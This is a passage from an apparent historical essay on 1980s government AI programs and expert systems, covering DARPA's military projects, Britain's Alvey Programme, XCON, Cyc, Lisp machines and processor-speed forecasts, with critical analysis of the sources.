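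Speed turned out to be the more manageable problem. Each of the five expert systems had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. MYCIN's builders had encountered contradictions between rules, but here the contradictions were between whole programs, and a pilot has only seconds to decide. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer the pilot's intentions and fit its advice to them. They made less progress on recognizing certain enemy maneuvers and predicting the resulting positions.

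Accounts differ on why the system never reached a cockpit. Good Science Project says the air force was so pleased with the 1988 demonstration that it decided to aim for a working aircraft system within three years, then found the technology inadequate. Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, remembered it as a shock. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the change in response to political pressure for usable products. The engineers, who could no longer risk failure, switched to a more conservative software design. The final demonstration in June 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza called the behavior of the displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

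Lizza's account deserves more weight on who gave the order, because he was there. But in 1991 he and Sheila Banks, the project's chief engineer, wrote that the program had often needed "nonexistent technology", including reasoning under uncertainty, models of the pilot, and ways to verify a knowledge-based system. A longer schedule would not necessarily have produced these. The lack of verification methods was especially serious, because the air force could not responsibly install software that advises a pilot in combat without good evidence of how it would behave.

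### Battle management at sea

The battle manager was designed to be the most ambitious of the three. It was supposed to display the whole battle area, hypothesize about the enemy's intentions, generate possible responses, simulate the outcome of each, write the operations plan and revise its own rules after every engagement. The navy ended up with separate, smaller systems on shore and at sea.

The shore system was for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Like the Pilot's Associate, it consisted of five expert systems, for tracking the readiness of ships, comparing American and enemy strength, simulating campaigns, writing operations plans and evaluating strategy. DARPA and the navy set up a test room near the operations center and fed it the same data the staff received. Naval officers used each prototype and told the developers what was wrong with it.

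The readiness system, called FRESH, went into the test room in June 1986. By 1987 the navy used it routinely, and it was finishing jobs in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours. Officers could question it in ordinary naval English through a program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. The system for comparing forces was also in full operation by the end of the decade, and the navy made the project part of a larger command system. Work on the other three systems, for simulation, planning and strategy, did not begin until 1988.

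The shipboard system continued an older Carnegie Mellon project and went aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. It could not keep up with events in real time, but it was useful enough in fleet exercises that the navy took an improved version on a six-month tour. Most of the knowledge base was secret and the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearances, so they built the software around invented data. Twice a year they sent it to a navy laboratory, which added the real knowledge and removed it before returning the software.

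Hand-written rules therefore produced working military systems, which should count in the method's favor. They did well at tracking which ships were ready for what, a job with reliable data, established procedures and nearby experts who could correct the rules. The navy also wanted the result and helped pay for it, unlike the army with its vehicle. These systems were still far from being able to work out what an enemy admiral intended.

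### DART and the claim that it paid for everything

The most famous success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was not in the 1983 plan. It helped military planners move forces overseas. Planners have to decide which ships and aircraft will carry what, how to load them and which routes they should take, and then redo the plan when a ship breaks down. Steve Cross, the DARPA manager in charge, compared the planners to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight". DART used expert systems to cut the work from days or weeks to hours, and it could produce several plans for comparison.

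DART's reputation rests on the Gulf War of 1991. In a popular version of the story, DART repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. People usually credit this claim to Victor Reis, who was in a position to know something about it. In an interview with DARPA (2007), Reis recalled that he became acting director within months of joining the agency as deputy and led it until Thanksgiving 1991. He also had a reason to value such a story, since his job included defending the agency's budget. Roland and Shiman report a weaker version, in which DART's contribution to the war justified the AI spending of one program, Strategic Computing. They introduce it with "is said to", name no source and give no figure.

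Even the weaker version is a large claim. DARPA's computing office budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989, so a decade of spending at those rates comes to between $300 million and $500 million. DART certainly saved planners' time, but the salaries for that time could not have added up to that much. The saving would have to come from ships and aircraft that left fuller or sooner, and measuring it would require an estimate of how the same move would have gone with the old methods.

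The sources also give different dates for DART's use. Roland and Shiman write that the military used it in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the developers built a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to the US Transportation Command as the fighting began in 1991. By then much of the force was already in place. Reis recalled in his interview that the management method he brought to DARPA forced people to "put numbers on things". Nobody seems to have done that for DART, so the story is good evidence that the tool impressed the people who ran the war, but not of what it saved.

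### When vehicles could drive themselves

Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, write that the Autonomous Land Vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". DARPA later returned to driving but managed the work differently. In 2003 it announced the Grand Challenge, a prize for a car that could cover more than 130 miles of desert trails without a driver, and let the entrants choose the technology.

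In 2004 no car lasted 30 minutes, but a year later five finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won, and the team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, credits "machine learning and adaptive intelligence" for the victory. Stanley's laser scanners found smooth ground close to the car, and its software learned from those patches how drivable ground looked to the camera, so that it could recognize such ground farther ahead. It kept relearning as the light and the surface changed. This directly addressed the problems that sunlight and dirt had caused in Colorado, where engineers had to anticipate each condition.

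Stanley covered four times the distance in the 1983 plan, at an average of about 30 kilometers an hour. The plan's last vision objective was for fiscal year 1992, so its distance forecast was about 13 years too early. The planners did better on computing. Stanley's six ordinary processors executed, by a rough count, around 10 billion instructions a second. That is at the bottom of the range in the plan's vehicle section and a hundredth of the trillion in its vision section.

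The race was also easier than the military task in some respects. DARPA gave each team a list of satellite coordinates to follow, so the cars did not have to choose a route across open country or find their position from landmarks, and they had no targets to identify. Navlab-II had already driven three times as fast on the highway in the 1990s.

Larry Page, a founder of Google, was a spectator in 2005. A few years later he persuaded Thrun to start the company's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of the early members were veterans of the Grand Challenge, including Chris Urmson, who had directed the Carnegie Mellon team that won DARPA's later race through city streets. Thrun argues that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. He is obviously attached to that story, and engineers elsewhere were also working on the problem, but the connection between the prize and Waymo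 is clear.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 28 years after the date of the plan's last vision objective, and by 2026 it was selling them in several American cities. Waymo's task is harder than the planners' because city traffic is full of people whose behavior the car has to predict, which the vehicle planned in 1983 would seldom have faced. It is easier because the company maps the streets in detail beforehand, which an army cannot do behind enemy lines. The cars rely on laser scanners, which the Autonomous Land Vehicle already carried in 1985, and on neural networks trained on large collections of driving data. Engineers still write some of the software by hand, but they did not build it by collecting 6,500 rules from expert navigators.

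## Britain's Alvey Programme and other replies to Japan

In September 1981 Japan's trade ministry invited Britain's Department of Industry to send observers to the Tokyo conference where it would announce the Fifth Generation project. Six people went, including a senior official, a defense scientist and three professors. They came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about a new kind of computing, and eighteen months later the British government approved a £350 million program. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, reconstructed the steps in between from interviews with 61 officials, industrialists, academics and others. This evidence suggests that the conference strongly influenced the timing and size of the British program, but had less influence on its contents.

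### From Tokyo to the Alvey report

Parts of the plan predated the conference. The Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, was about to cut its microelectronics budget by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided to resist the cut by proposing a national program so large that the budget would have to grow. Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski were already lobbying the same committee for a special program in AI, and had met Clarke about it in August. After the news from Tokyo, all of them had an argument that ministers could follow.

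In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop in Abingdon, where academics and officials drafted a proposal. They asked for £250 million over five years with a "single focus" on intelligent knowledge-based systems, the British term for AI programs built on stored knowledge, including expert systems. Later that month the Tokyo team briefed British companies privately. The companies wanted further study, so the department asked John Alvey of British Telecom to chair a committee, which reported in September.

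| Area | Workshop, January 1982 | Alvey committee, September 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | £65m | £90m |
| Computer-aided chip design | £45m | £25m |
| Software engineering | £30m | £70m |
| Research on knowledge-based systems | £30m | £26m |
| Demonstration projects | £30m | £58m |
| Man-machine interface (speech, images, displays) | £5m | £44m |
| Other | £45m | £39m |
| Total | £250m | £352m |

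The total rose by £100 million, while the money for research on knowledge-based systems fell. Keliher attributes this to the committee's membership. Most of its twelve members came from chip, computer and software companies or from government. The only academic joined after the first meeting, although most AI researchers worked in universities. The software and hardware members never agreed on priorities, and Keliher describes the result as log-rolling that gave both sides more, so the £26 million is a poor guide to what anyone thought of expert systems. The chip plan was largely an edited version of a draft for a European program, ESPRIT, because the industrialist who wrote it refused to start again from "a blank sheet of paper".

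Ministers and their advisers lacked the knowledge to question the choice of technologies, so they argued about money and management. The committee wanted the government to pay 90 percent of the cost of industrial research whose results would circulate widely. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, insisted on 50 percent, which shut out many small firms. The government's statement announcing the program on 28 April 1983 referred to "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The government provided £200 million, and industry was to pay the rest.

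### Shared research instead of one machine

The committee considered a central institute like ICOT but quickly dropped the idea, partly because members expected companies to reject technology that someone else had developed. Firms and universities would instead work in teams from their own laboratories. Members expected rivals to cooperate more readily on research that was still far from the market, which the program called "pre-competitive", a term nobody defined.

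Britain copied cooperation among rivals more closely than any other part of the Japanese model, though Thatcher doubted that it would suit British habits. It worked better than she feared. By 1987 the program had 313 projects, almost 200 of which joined companies with universities, and nearly everyone Keliher interviewed praised the collaboration.

Alvey's most expensive project, at £16 million, was Flagship, a parallel computer similar in approach to Japan's. The manufacturer ICL was building it with Plessey, Imperial College and Manchester University. Flagship belonged to the knowledge-based systems area, which had spent £34.7 million by 1987, including £16.9 million on computer architecture and £3.1 million on demonstrations of knowledge-based systems. As in the Japanese and American programs, a large share of the money for machine intelligence went into hardware.

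### Which targets had dates

The chip makers set the clearest targets. They measured progress by the width of the lines etched on a chip. They planned to demonstrate lines of 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) by the end of 1985 and one micron by mid-1987, and to have the one-micron process ready for production by 1989. In 1986 all the projects to develop a complete manufacturing process were behind schedule, by about nine months on average. One Alvey director expected Britain to still be two or three years behind the Americans and Japanese when the program ended.

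For knowledge-based systems, the committee's objectives were to promote research "in all aspects", to make sure that development followed, and to stimulate prototypes. They set no task, number or date. Almost any spending would have met them, so meeting them could not show whether expert systems worked.

One of the demonstration projects did include a proper capability forecast. Plessey led a team that aimed to build, by 1989, a word processor that could take dictation with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words. DARPA's target was 10,000 words by 1992. Plessey's team reached 5,000 by April 1986, but the company stopped work in 1987, after receiving £700,000 in grants. It said it could not raise the money to continue and blamed the lack of a powerful enough computer.

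### Expert systems in British companies

The Alvey Directorate, the small office that ran the program, had commissioned a survey of expert systems in 1984. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated it in *Expert systems in UK business*. They approached ten users of the technology, such as British Coal and Shell, and five consultancies and software suppliers. They chose organizations likely to have interesting experience and left out the banks, which they thought were not ready to talk.

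The most experienced companies, all giant corporations or suppliers, had 8 to 12 expert systems in operation. A slightly larger group had 2 to 5, and some famous companies had none. A typical British company probably had fewer, given how the two consultants picked their sample. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because companies kept their most valuable projects secret and talked more freely about simple ones.

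The average team had two or three people. A system usually took three months to two years of one person's time. Most systems ran on personal computers and used inexpensive British shells, and Prolog played only a minor part.

One of British Telecom's systems helped staff repair office telephones. A knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system wrote its 270 rules in 14 weeks, using less than ten days of the expert's time. That is about 19 rules a week, compared with Michie's estimate of two. A British Gas program predicted how long the tubing in a gas well would resist corrosion. It cut the job from half a day to a few minutes, although the company had written it only to try out a shell. British Coal's program for predicting dangerous releases of methane had roughly 700 rules.

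The knowledge acquisition bottleneck seems absent from these cases because the companies avoided it. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins explained that when expertise was hard to extract, a company chose another project, and there were always plenty of easier ones. They also warned that large systems are "not merely smaller projects that have grown" and need a different design from the start. Their biggest example had about a fortieth of the 30,000 rules in DARPA's plan, so its success is weak evidence that the plan was feasible.

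The two consultants were enthusiasts who expected the number of working systems in Britain to rise sharply within a year. Yet they wrote that business programs contained nothing "remotely akin to natural intelligence", and they thought the gap between what researchers said and what companies could use had frightened managers away.

### How evaluators judged the program

Erik Arnold, a management consultant, reviewed the achievements and weaknesses of the knowledge-based systems area. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), he judged it a big success in reviving AI in Britain. The field had lost its momentum in the early 1970s and was so weak that, when Japan made its announcement, probably only one university department could do the research. By 1987, 36 universities and polytechnics were taking part, and 36 employees, mostly from companies, had spent six months learning the techniques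 at a university or institute.

Arnold's verdict is convincing as a judgment about people and institutions, but a country can revive a research field around a method that later disappoints. Keliher reports less encouraging figures from the program's monitoring officers, who assessed 185 industrial projects partway through. They rated commercial exploitation good or excellent in 43 percent of the chip projects and 26 percent of the knowledge-based systems projects. An insider also told Keliher that British researchers still bought American tools such as IntelliCorp's KEE.

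Keliher concluded that the program had not restored Britain's competitiveness in most areas of information technology, and that whether it had any lasting benefit was an open question. The method has an obvious weakness, because many of the 61 people interviewed had run the program or received its money. Their complaints also need care, since software people said that the chip makers had taken too much and chip makers said the reverse. The evidence that the goals were vague is stronger because it does not depend on the interviews and can be checked against the program's objectives.

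The final official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy 1991), came too late to affect the main decision about what should follow. Two of the program's three funders, the trade department and the research council, had commissioned it. A committee of industrialists, academics and officials had already asked for a successor. *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* (Stansell) put the cost at $800 million for research and $700 million for applications. The government preferred to rely mainly on ESPRIT. In April 1988, an opposition member of parliament complained that this had left "a void" in support for new techniques (Hansard 1988). *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler 1990) compared Alvey's £200 million of public money over five years with less than £60 million over three years for the domestic program that came next.

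Brian Oakley, who directed the program until 1987, accepted in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact had been disappointing and argued that paying for research is not enough to build an industry. He credited the program with closer ties between companies and universities and with a pool of skilled people, which agrees with Arnold's finding. Ostler, who had worked for the successor program, thought part of the trouble was that the directorate had organized research by technology rather than by the uses companies might have for it.

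### ESPRIT

The European Community's program, ESPRIT, began in 1979 as an idea of Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, who worried that Europe lagged behind Japan and the United States. He brought together twelve large electronics companies, including GEC, Plessey and ICL, and they designed the program themselves. It covered chips, software, office systems, advanced information processing and computer-controlled manufacturing. Companies from different countries had to work together, and the Community paid half the cost, about £450 million over five years. In the first round, in 1984, ESPRIT received 441 proposals and approved 108. By 1987 the results included a standard for exchanging office documents and a shared set of software tools that Keliher credits with wide industrial impact. European companies also signed many more agreements with one another in these years, but Keliher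 could not tell whether ESPRIT was the cause.

### Counting the governments

In a guest editorial in ICL's technical journal (ICL 1987), Oakley called the Japanese announcement "the trigger" for a rush of programs. He listed Strategic Computing, Alvey, ESPRIT, the Texas research company MCC, which had more than 20 corporate backers, and a center in Munich that ICL, Bull and Siemens had set up. He then added that the announcement had "at least" given them publicity. For ESPRIT, this weaker claim must be the right one, since the idea was two years older than the conference.

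Japan, the United States, Britain and a group of European companies all put money into knowledge-based computing. Their agreement is evidence that they had good reasons only to the extent that each had looked into the approach for itself.

Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 20 percent chance of working, and thinks a government that studies it independently is twice as likely to back it if it will work as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, one government's backing raises the estimate to 33 percent, and backing from three independent governments raises it to 67 percent. If the second and third governments back the method only because the first did, the estimate should stay at 33 percent, however much they spend.

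The governments' judgments about AI were only partly independent. DARPA had supplied most of the American money for AI in the 1960s and early 1970s, so its officials had knowledge of their own. But the governments were also drawing on the same small group of researchers. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins point out that Japan's planners acknowledged Western research as a major source. Kowalski's work was part of the case for logic programming in Tokyo, and he was also lobbying for AI money in London. After the conference, British AI researchers whose field had been a backwater found themselves "feted and funded". A Japanese ministry's decision to fund their ideas had added no evidence that the ideas worked.

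Britain's copy of the Japanese program was inaccurate. Ostler, who had worked in Fujitsu's laboratories in Tokyo, noticed that Oakley believed knowledge-based systems had led the program. In fact its leading work was in machine design and logic programming, and knowledge-based systems were one possible use. Britain's departures from the Japanese model, such as its refusal to build a central institute, are better evidence of what British planners thought than the parts it copied. The best evidence about knowledge-based systems themselves is what British companies bought, since they had to live with the results. They mostly bought small shells for personal computers.

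A Treasury official told Keliher about a check for weak arguments called the "Red Jelly Test". Officials replaced the name of a technology in a funding request with "red jelly" and looked at whether the case still made sense. If it did, the department had given no reason to prefer that technology to any other. The argument that Japan was investing heavily and Britain must not fall behind works just as well for red jelly, but Alvey apparently passed anyway.

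## Large rule bases and special-purpose machines in use

British companies mostly kept their expert systems small, but Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, expanded one for years while its factories depended on it. By 1987 the system had 6,200 rules, nearly as many as DARPA's planners had wanted for steering a vehicle.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers from a list of about 400, so nearly every order was different. Employees called technical editors had to spot missing or incompatible parts and tell the factory how to assemble the machine. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. In December 1978 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University offered to build an expert system to do it. One of them, McDermott, told the story in *The Formative Years* (1981). The university called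 the program R1, and Digital renamed it XCON.

The April 1979 prototype had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September it had 750, so the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. McDermott and his colleagues wrote all of them in less than one person-year. They averaged at least 14 rules per person-week, compared with Michie's estimate of two, so getting the knowledge out of the experts was not the slow part here.

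Digital then tested the program on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. XCON went into regular use in January 1980, and managers expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. But from May to December, the factories reported problems with about 40 percent of orders. The reports divided about evenly among five causes: wrong data about a part, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. The first three were faults in the program, so it was failing on roughly a quarter of orders. McDermott's explanation was that the 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

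Some of XCON's problems came from knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. It placed the cabinets in a straight line, as if every room were indefinitely long, so it could not work out the exact lengths of some cables. It also added missing parts to incomplete orders. This was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory complained because its practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. Bobrow and colleagues noted that the rules in such systems often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain, which makes the systems brittle.

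| Date | Rules | Source or event |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital begins moving to a new rule language |

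Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, gives the figure of 2,500 in a 1983 talk published as *R1 And Beyond*. The figures for 1982 and November 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned web history that draws on a retrospective by Digital's staff. The history adds that by late 1983 the program also needed descriptions of 5,500 components.

XCON saved Digital more than it cost. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was right 95 to 98 percent of the time, and was estimated to save the company $25 million a year. That comes to perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 an order. The six experts had needed only about an hour to check most of the test orders, so the editors' time cannot account for much of this. If the figure is right, most of the saving must have come from avoiding delays and machines that arrived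 with parts missing, and savings of that kind are harder to estimate.

### Why upkeep grew faster than the rule base

By 1987 Digital's staff were changing about half of XCON's 6,200 rules every year, or about 60 a week. Digital kept bringing out new machines, and each one made some of the rules wrong or incomplete, whereas most medical knowledge stays true for years.

Large rule bases needed specially trained staff. When Digital took XCON over from Carnegie Mellon, it set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain the rules and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. The rule writers took about three months to become proficient in the programming language, and the group needed about a year and much help from the university before it could manage alone. Digital later started a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.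 Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Each change also became harder to make, because what one rule does depends on the others. XCON ran in a language called OPS. If two rules apply at once, and one of them matches all the data that the other does and more besides, OPS fires the more specific rule. The three rules below are simplified and partly invented:

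- Rule A: if a module is waiting and a backplane (the board that modules plug into) has enough free slots, insert the module.
- Rule B: if the same is true, and the module also needs panel space that it does not have, look for panel space.
- Rule C: if the same is true, and the backplane is also carrying a heavy load, look for another backplane.

Suppose the program starts with Rule A, and an engineer adds Rule B. Rule A then stops firing for modules that lack panel space, although nobody has edited it. Later another engineer adds Rule C for a different kind of module. Then an order includes a module that lacks panel space, and the only free backplane is heavily loaded. B and C both apply, and neither is a special case of the other, so OPS has to choose between them some other way. If it fires B first, it may find panel space for a position that it then abandons. To prevent this, the engineer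 who adds Rule C has to know about Rule B.

A set of three rules has three pairs that might interfere with each other, and a set of a hundred has 4,950. Between XCON's prototype and 1987, its number of rules grew 25-fold and its number of pairs grew more than 600-fold, from about 31,000 to 19 million.

Only a small share of those pairs could conflict, because McDermott had sorted the rules by subtask. If 6,200 rules fall into groups of 20 that never affect one another, only about 59,000 pairs matter, and upkeep grows no faster than the number of rules. But the groups did affect one another, because every subtask changed a shared description of the half-built machine that later subtasks relied on. Going from 6,200 rules to DARPA's 30,000 would therefore have multiplied upkeep by between 5, if the groups had stayed separate, and 23, if each change had to be checked against every other rule.

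McDermott had good evidence that XCON could be extended easily. In 1980 his group gave the program two abilities that nobody had planned for, and hardly had to change the existing rules. But he and three colleagues had also just spent four person-months completely rewriting it, because adding rules one at a time had left it convoluted. The rewrite cut it from 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do more. McDermott expected to have to rewrite it again. In 1987 Digital was rewriting XCON in RIME, a new language it had designed to make rules easier to maintain. The program still performed well, but it was getting steadily harder to change.

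At Digital, the project started quickly, but the work of acquiring knowledge continued for as long as the program was in use. This differs from the usual description of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck as a difficulty at the start of a project, when an engineer has to get rules out of an expert.

### Cyc and the date for common sense

Douglas Lenat had a more ambitious answer to brittleness, which was to write down the common knowledge that programs lacked. He started the Cyc project to do this in 1984 at MCC, the research company in Texas. He liked to tell how he had described his rusty old car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, and it diagnosed measles because it lacked the knowledge that cars do not catch diseases.

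Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) argued that a program needs a large store of knowledge before it can learn well. People learn by building on what they already know, for instance by noticing that a new thing resembles a familiar one. A program that knows very little therefore learns very slowly, and Lenat thought his own earlier learning programs had stopped making progress for this reason. One remedy was to build a robot and raise it like a child. The other was to enter the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer can assume every reader knows, after which the program could learn by reading.

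Cyc had about half a million entries in 1989. Lenat expected it to have ten times as many by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At about that point, he thought, it would become cheaper to let the program learn mostly on its own from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his paper's title was "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began, but he also wrote that the schedule had not changed.

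He expected the work to speed up as the knowledge base grew. His staff did not allow themselves a ready-made term such as "lays eggs in water" unless Cyc already had terms for eggs and water, so the early years were slow. Later, more of the necessary terms were already there, and he reported that each new fact took less and less work to enter.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of effort had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms, from which the program had inferred and stored millions more. The number had apparently doubled in six years instead of growing a hundredfold, though entries and axioms may not be quite the same unit. An earlier progress report, *Cyc*, had put the eventual size at around 100 million axioms.

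Cyc fell short of its schedule because the rate of entry rose too little. The first decade's rate of a million axioms in a person-century is 10,000 per person per year, or 40 per working day. At that rate, 100 million would take 10,000 person-years. According to a critical essay on the site Neon Vagabond, Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is 15,000 per person per year. The comparison is rough because some of the staff were writing software instead of entering facts, but a 50 percent improvement is far less than the schedule needed.

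The original labor estimate was generous. *From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant* describes a plan for three ten-year efforts, each taking between two and ten person-centuries: building the knowledge base, teaching the program to understand language, and automating discovery. The project eventually used 20 person-centuries, enough for all three efforts at a middling estimate, but produced less than a third of the 100 million axioms.

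Cyc did find uses. The Cleveland Clinic used it to let medical researchers ask a database questions in English about heart surgery patients. It was also used for a database on terrorist groups and a program that taught arithmetic to schoolchildren. These were real products, but each needed further work by Cyc specialists, and none involved a machine that had taught itself by reading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported a new attempt to sell the technology and noted that the project had often seemed as if it might never reach the market.

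Verdicts on the project have generally been harsh, and the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure. In 2016 Lenat's defenders could still answer that neural networks were poor at common sense, and the magazine agreed that many people saw this as an important shortcoming. That defense is much weaker now, because from about 2020 language models trained on enormous amounts of text could answer a wide range of everyday questions without anyone first entering a base of common knowledge for them.

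Lenat correctly forecast that machines would acquire common knowledge by reading online texts, but his date was about 25 years too early. He was wrong that people would first have to enter knowledge by hand for machines to learn this way. Cyc can still derive conclusions by explicit steps from statements a person can inspect, which language models cannot do reliably.

### The market for Lisp machines

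Many builders of expert systems worked on Lisp machines, single-user computers designed to run Lisp. MIT's AI laboratory developed them in the 1970s. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both founded by people from the laboratory, began selling them around 1980, and Xerox and Texas Instruments followed with their own. Early models cost around $100,000.

For this money, the buyer got hardware support for common Lisp operations, such as addition. A Lisp program can add X and Y without declaring their types, so the computer has to check whether both are whole numbers as the program runs. An ordinary processor of the time needed several instructions to inspect X, inspect Y, add them, and check that the result was not too large. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with every item to mark its type, and its circuits checked those bits while they did the addition, all in one instruction. It had similar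 support for calling procedures and for reclaiming memory that a program no longer needed.

The Lisp machine market, often valued at half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Xerox and Texas Instruments left the business, and Symbolics shrank and filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Cheaper general-purpose workstations, from companies such as Sun Microsystems, had caught up with Lisp machines. Their processors still needed several instructions for a Lisp addition, but ran them so quickly that this no longer mattered much. Software companies such as Lucid and Franz sold good Lisp compilers for these workstations, and a compiler could leave out type checks wherever the programmer had declared the types. Lisp had also had a common standard since 1984, so customers could move their programs without rewriting them completely.

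Disappointment with expert systems probably also reduced demand for Lisp machines, and the timing makes the two causes hard to separate. But the hardware seems to have been the main cause, because customers kept buying expert-system software for ordinary computers after they stopped buying the machines. The British companies were already using personal computers, and General Motors had wanted Teknowledge's tools in C.

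### The forecast of processor speed

The case for special hardware rested on the DARPA planners' forecast that ordinary processors would get at most 20 to 30 percent faster each year. At 25 percent a year, a processor would be about 9.3 times as fast after ten years.

This was an accurate description of the past. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put the growth at about 25 percent a year until 1986 and 52 percent a year from then until about 2003. Growth of 50 percent a year for ten years gives a factor of 58.

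| Gain per year | Factor after ten years | Years to wipe out a fivefold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 25% | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 58 | 4.0 |

The last column shows how this affected the makers of special-purpose machines. Suppose a company builds a computer that runs Lisp or logic programs five times as fast as a general-purpose machine of the same price. If general-purpose machines improve by 25 percent a year, the company has seven years to sell its machine and design a better one before they catch up. At 50 percent it has four years, and designing a new processor, rewriting the system software and delivering the new machine to customers could easily take that long.

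The makers of Lisp machines could in principle have used the same improvements in chip technology, but they had too few customers to cover the cost of designing new processors. They had built perhaps 7,000 machines in all by 1988. A hypothetical design cost of $20 million would add almost $3,000 to the price of each machine if spread over 7,000 machines, but only $40 if spread over half a million. Japan's inference machines had even fewer users and faced the same problem.

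The faster rate applied to only part of the planners' decade. From 1983 to 1993, processor performance grew by about 25 percent a year for three years and 52 percent a year for seven, a total factor of about 37, or four times what the planners had expected. Existing expert systems ran 50 to 100 rules a second, and the target was 12,000. With the expected growth, ordinary processors would have reached between 470 and 930 rules a second by 1993, leaving special or parallel hardware to supply a further factor of 13 to 26. With the actual growth, they would have reached about 1,800 to 3,700, leaving a factor of 3 to 7.

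Better software could produce a speedup of that size. In 1980 XCON took about 15 minutes of computing per order on a VAX, and Digital wanted it to take less than two. Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, rewrote its interpreter in a lower-level language, and timing studies suggested that the new version would take about a minute and a half on the same machine. DARPA may already have assumed efficient software in its figure of 50 to 100 rules a second, so multiplying the two gains could count the software gain twice.

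The new processors were faster largely because their designers had simplified the instructions, so a chip could start a new one almost every clock cycle. DARPA had paid for much of the university research behind this approach, at Berkeley and Stanford, so its planners were extrapolating a trend that another of the agency's programs was about to break.

The planners had a stronger case for special hardware in vision, where the plan called for at least 10 billion instructions a second and a 37-fold gain was far from enough. Special hardware doesn't always lose to ordinary processors, and the old forecast of its success came true about twenty years late. The chips that train today's neural networks are highly specialized, but their makers sell them in very large numbers, and they came into wide use after the performance growth of ordinary processors had slowed to about 23 percent a year.

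### Whether rule systems became ordinary software

Defenders of expert systems often reply that the technique did not fail. On this view, companies absorbed it and stopped calling it AI.

Configuration software is good evidence for this. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces it from rule-based programs such as XCON, through "model-based" ones, to the mainstream products that companies now use to let customers design their own cars or kitchens. General-purpose rule engines also survive. Banks and insurers use them to decide who qualifies for a loan or policy, and Drools, a popular one, uses methods descended from Forgy's work on OPS to find the rules that apply.

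Configuration programs also had to separate facts about a part from instructions about what to do next, which XCON's rules had mixed. In model-based programs, the engineer describes each part, for instance how many slots it takes and how much power it draws, and states general constraints, such as that the parts in a cabinet may not draw more power than its supply provides. A general procedure then searches for a combination that satisfies them. When a new disk drive comes out, someone adds one description and does not have to look for every rule that mentions disk drives. Model-based programs kept the explicit knowledge but gave up the if-then rule as the main way to store it, so they count only partly as a success for the technique the 1980s government programs had bet on.

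It is harder to say how common working rule systems were. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' requests into detailed parameters for scheduling the telescope. It calls the program one of "a very few" rule-based systems that had ever gone into operation. In the same period, some large British companies each had a dozen in use. Both accounts can be right if most of the British systems were too small or informal for Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal to have counted or heard of them.

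The reply holds for small systems and for bounded tasks with a steady supply of corrections. A bank's loan rules are a few hundred statements that its own staff decided on, so nobody has to extract them from an expert, and the program handles only cases the bank has defined. DARPA's planners had expected rule bases to handle decisions that required the judgment of an admiral's staff. Some rule systems did become ordinary software on ordinary computers, mostly by avoiding such tasks.

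## How generations, winters and waves steered funding

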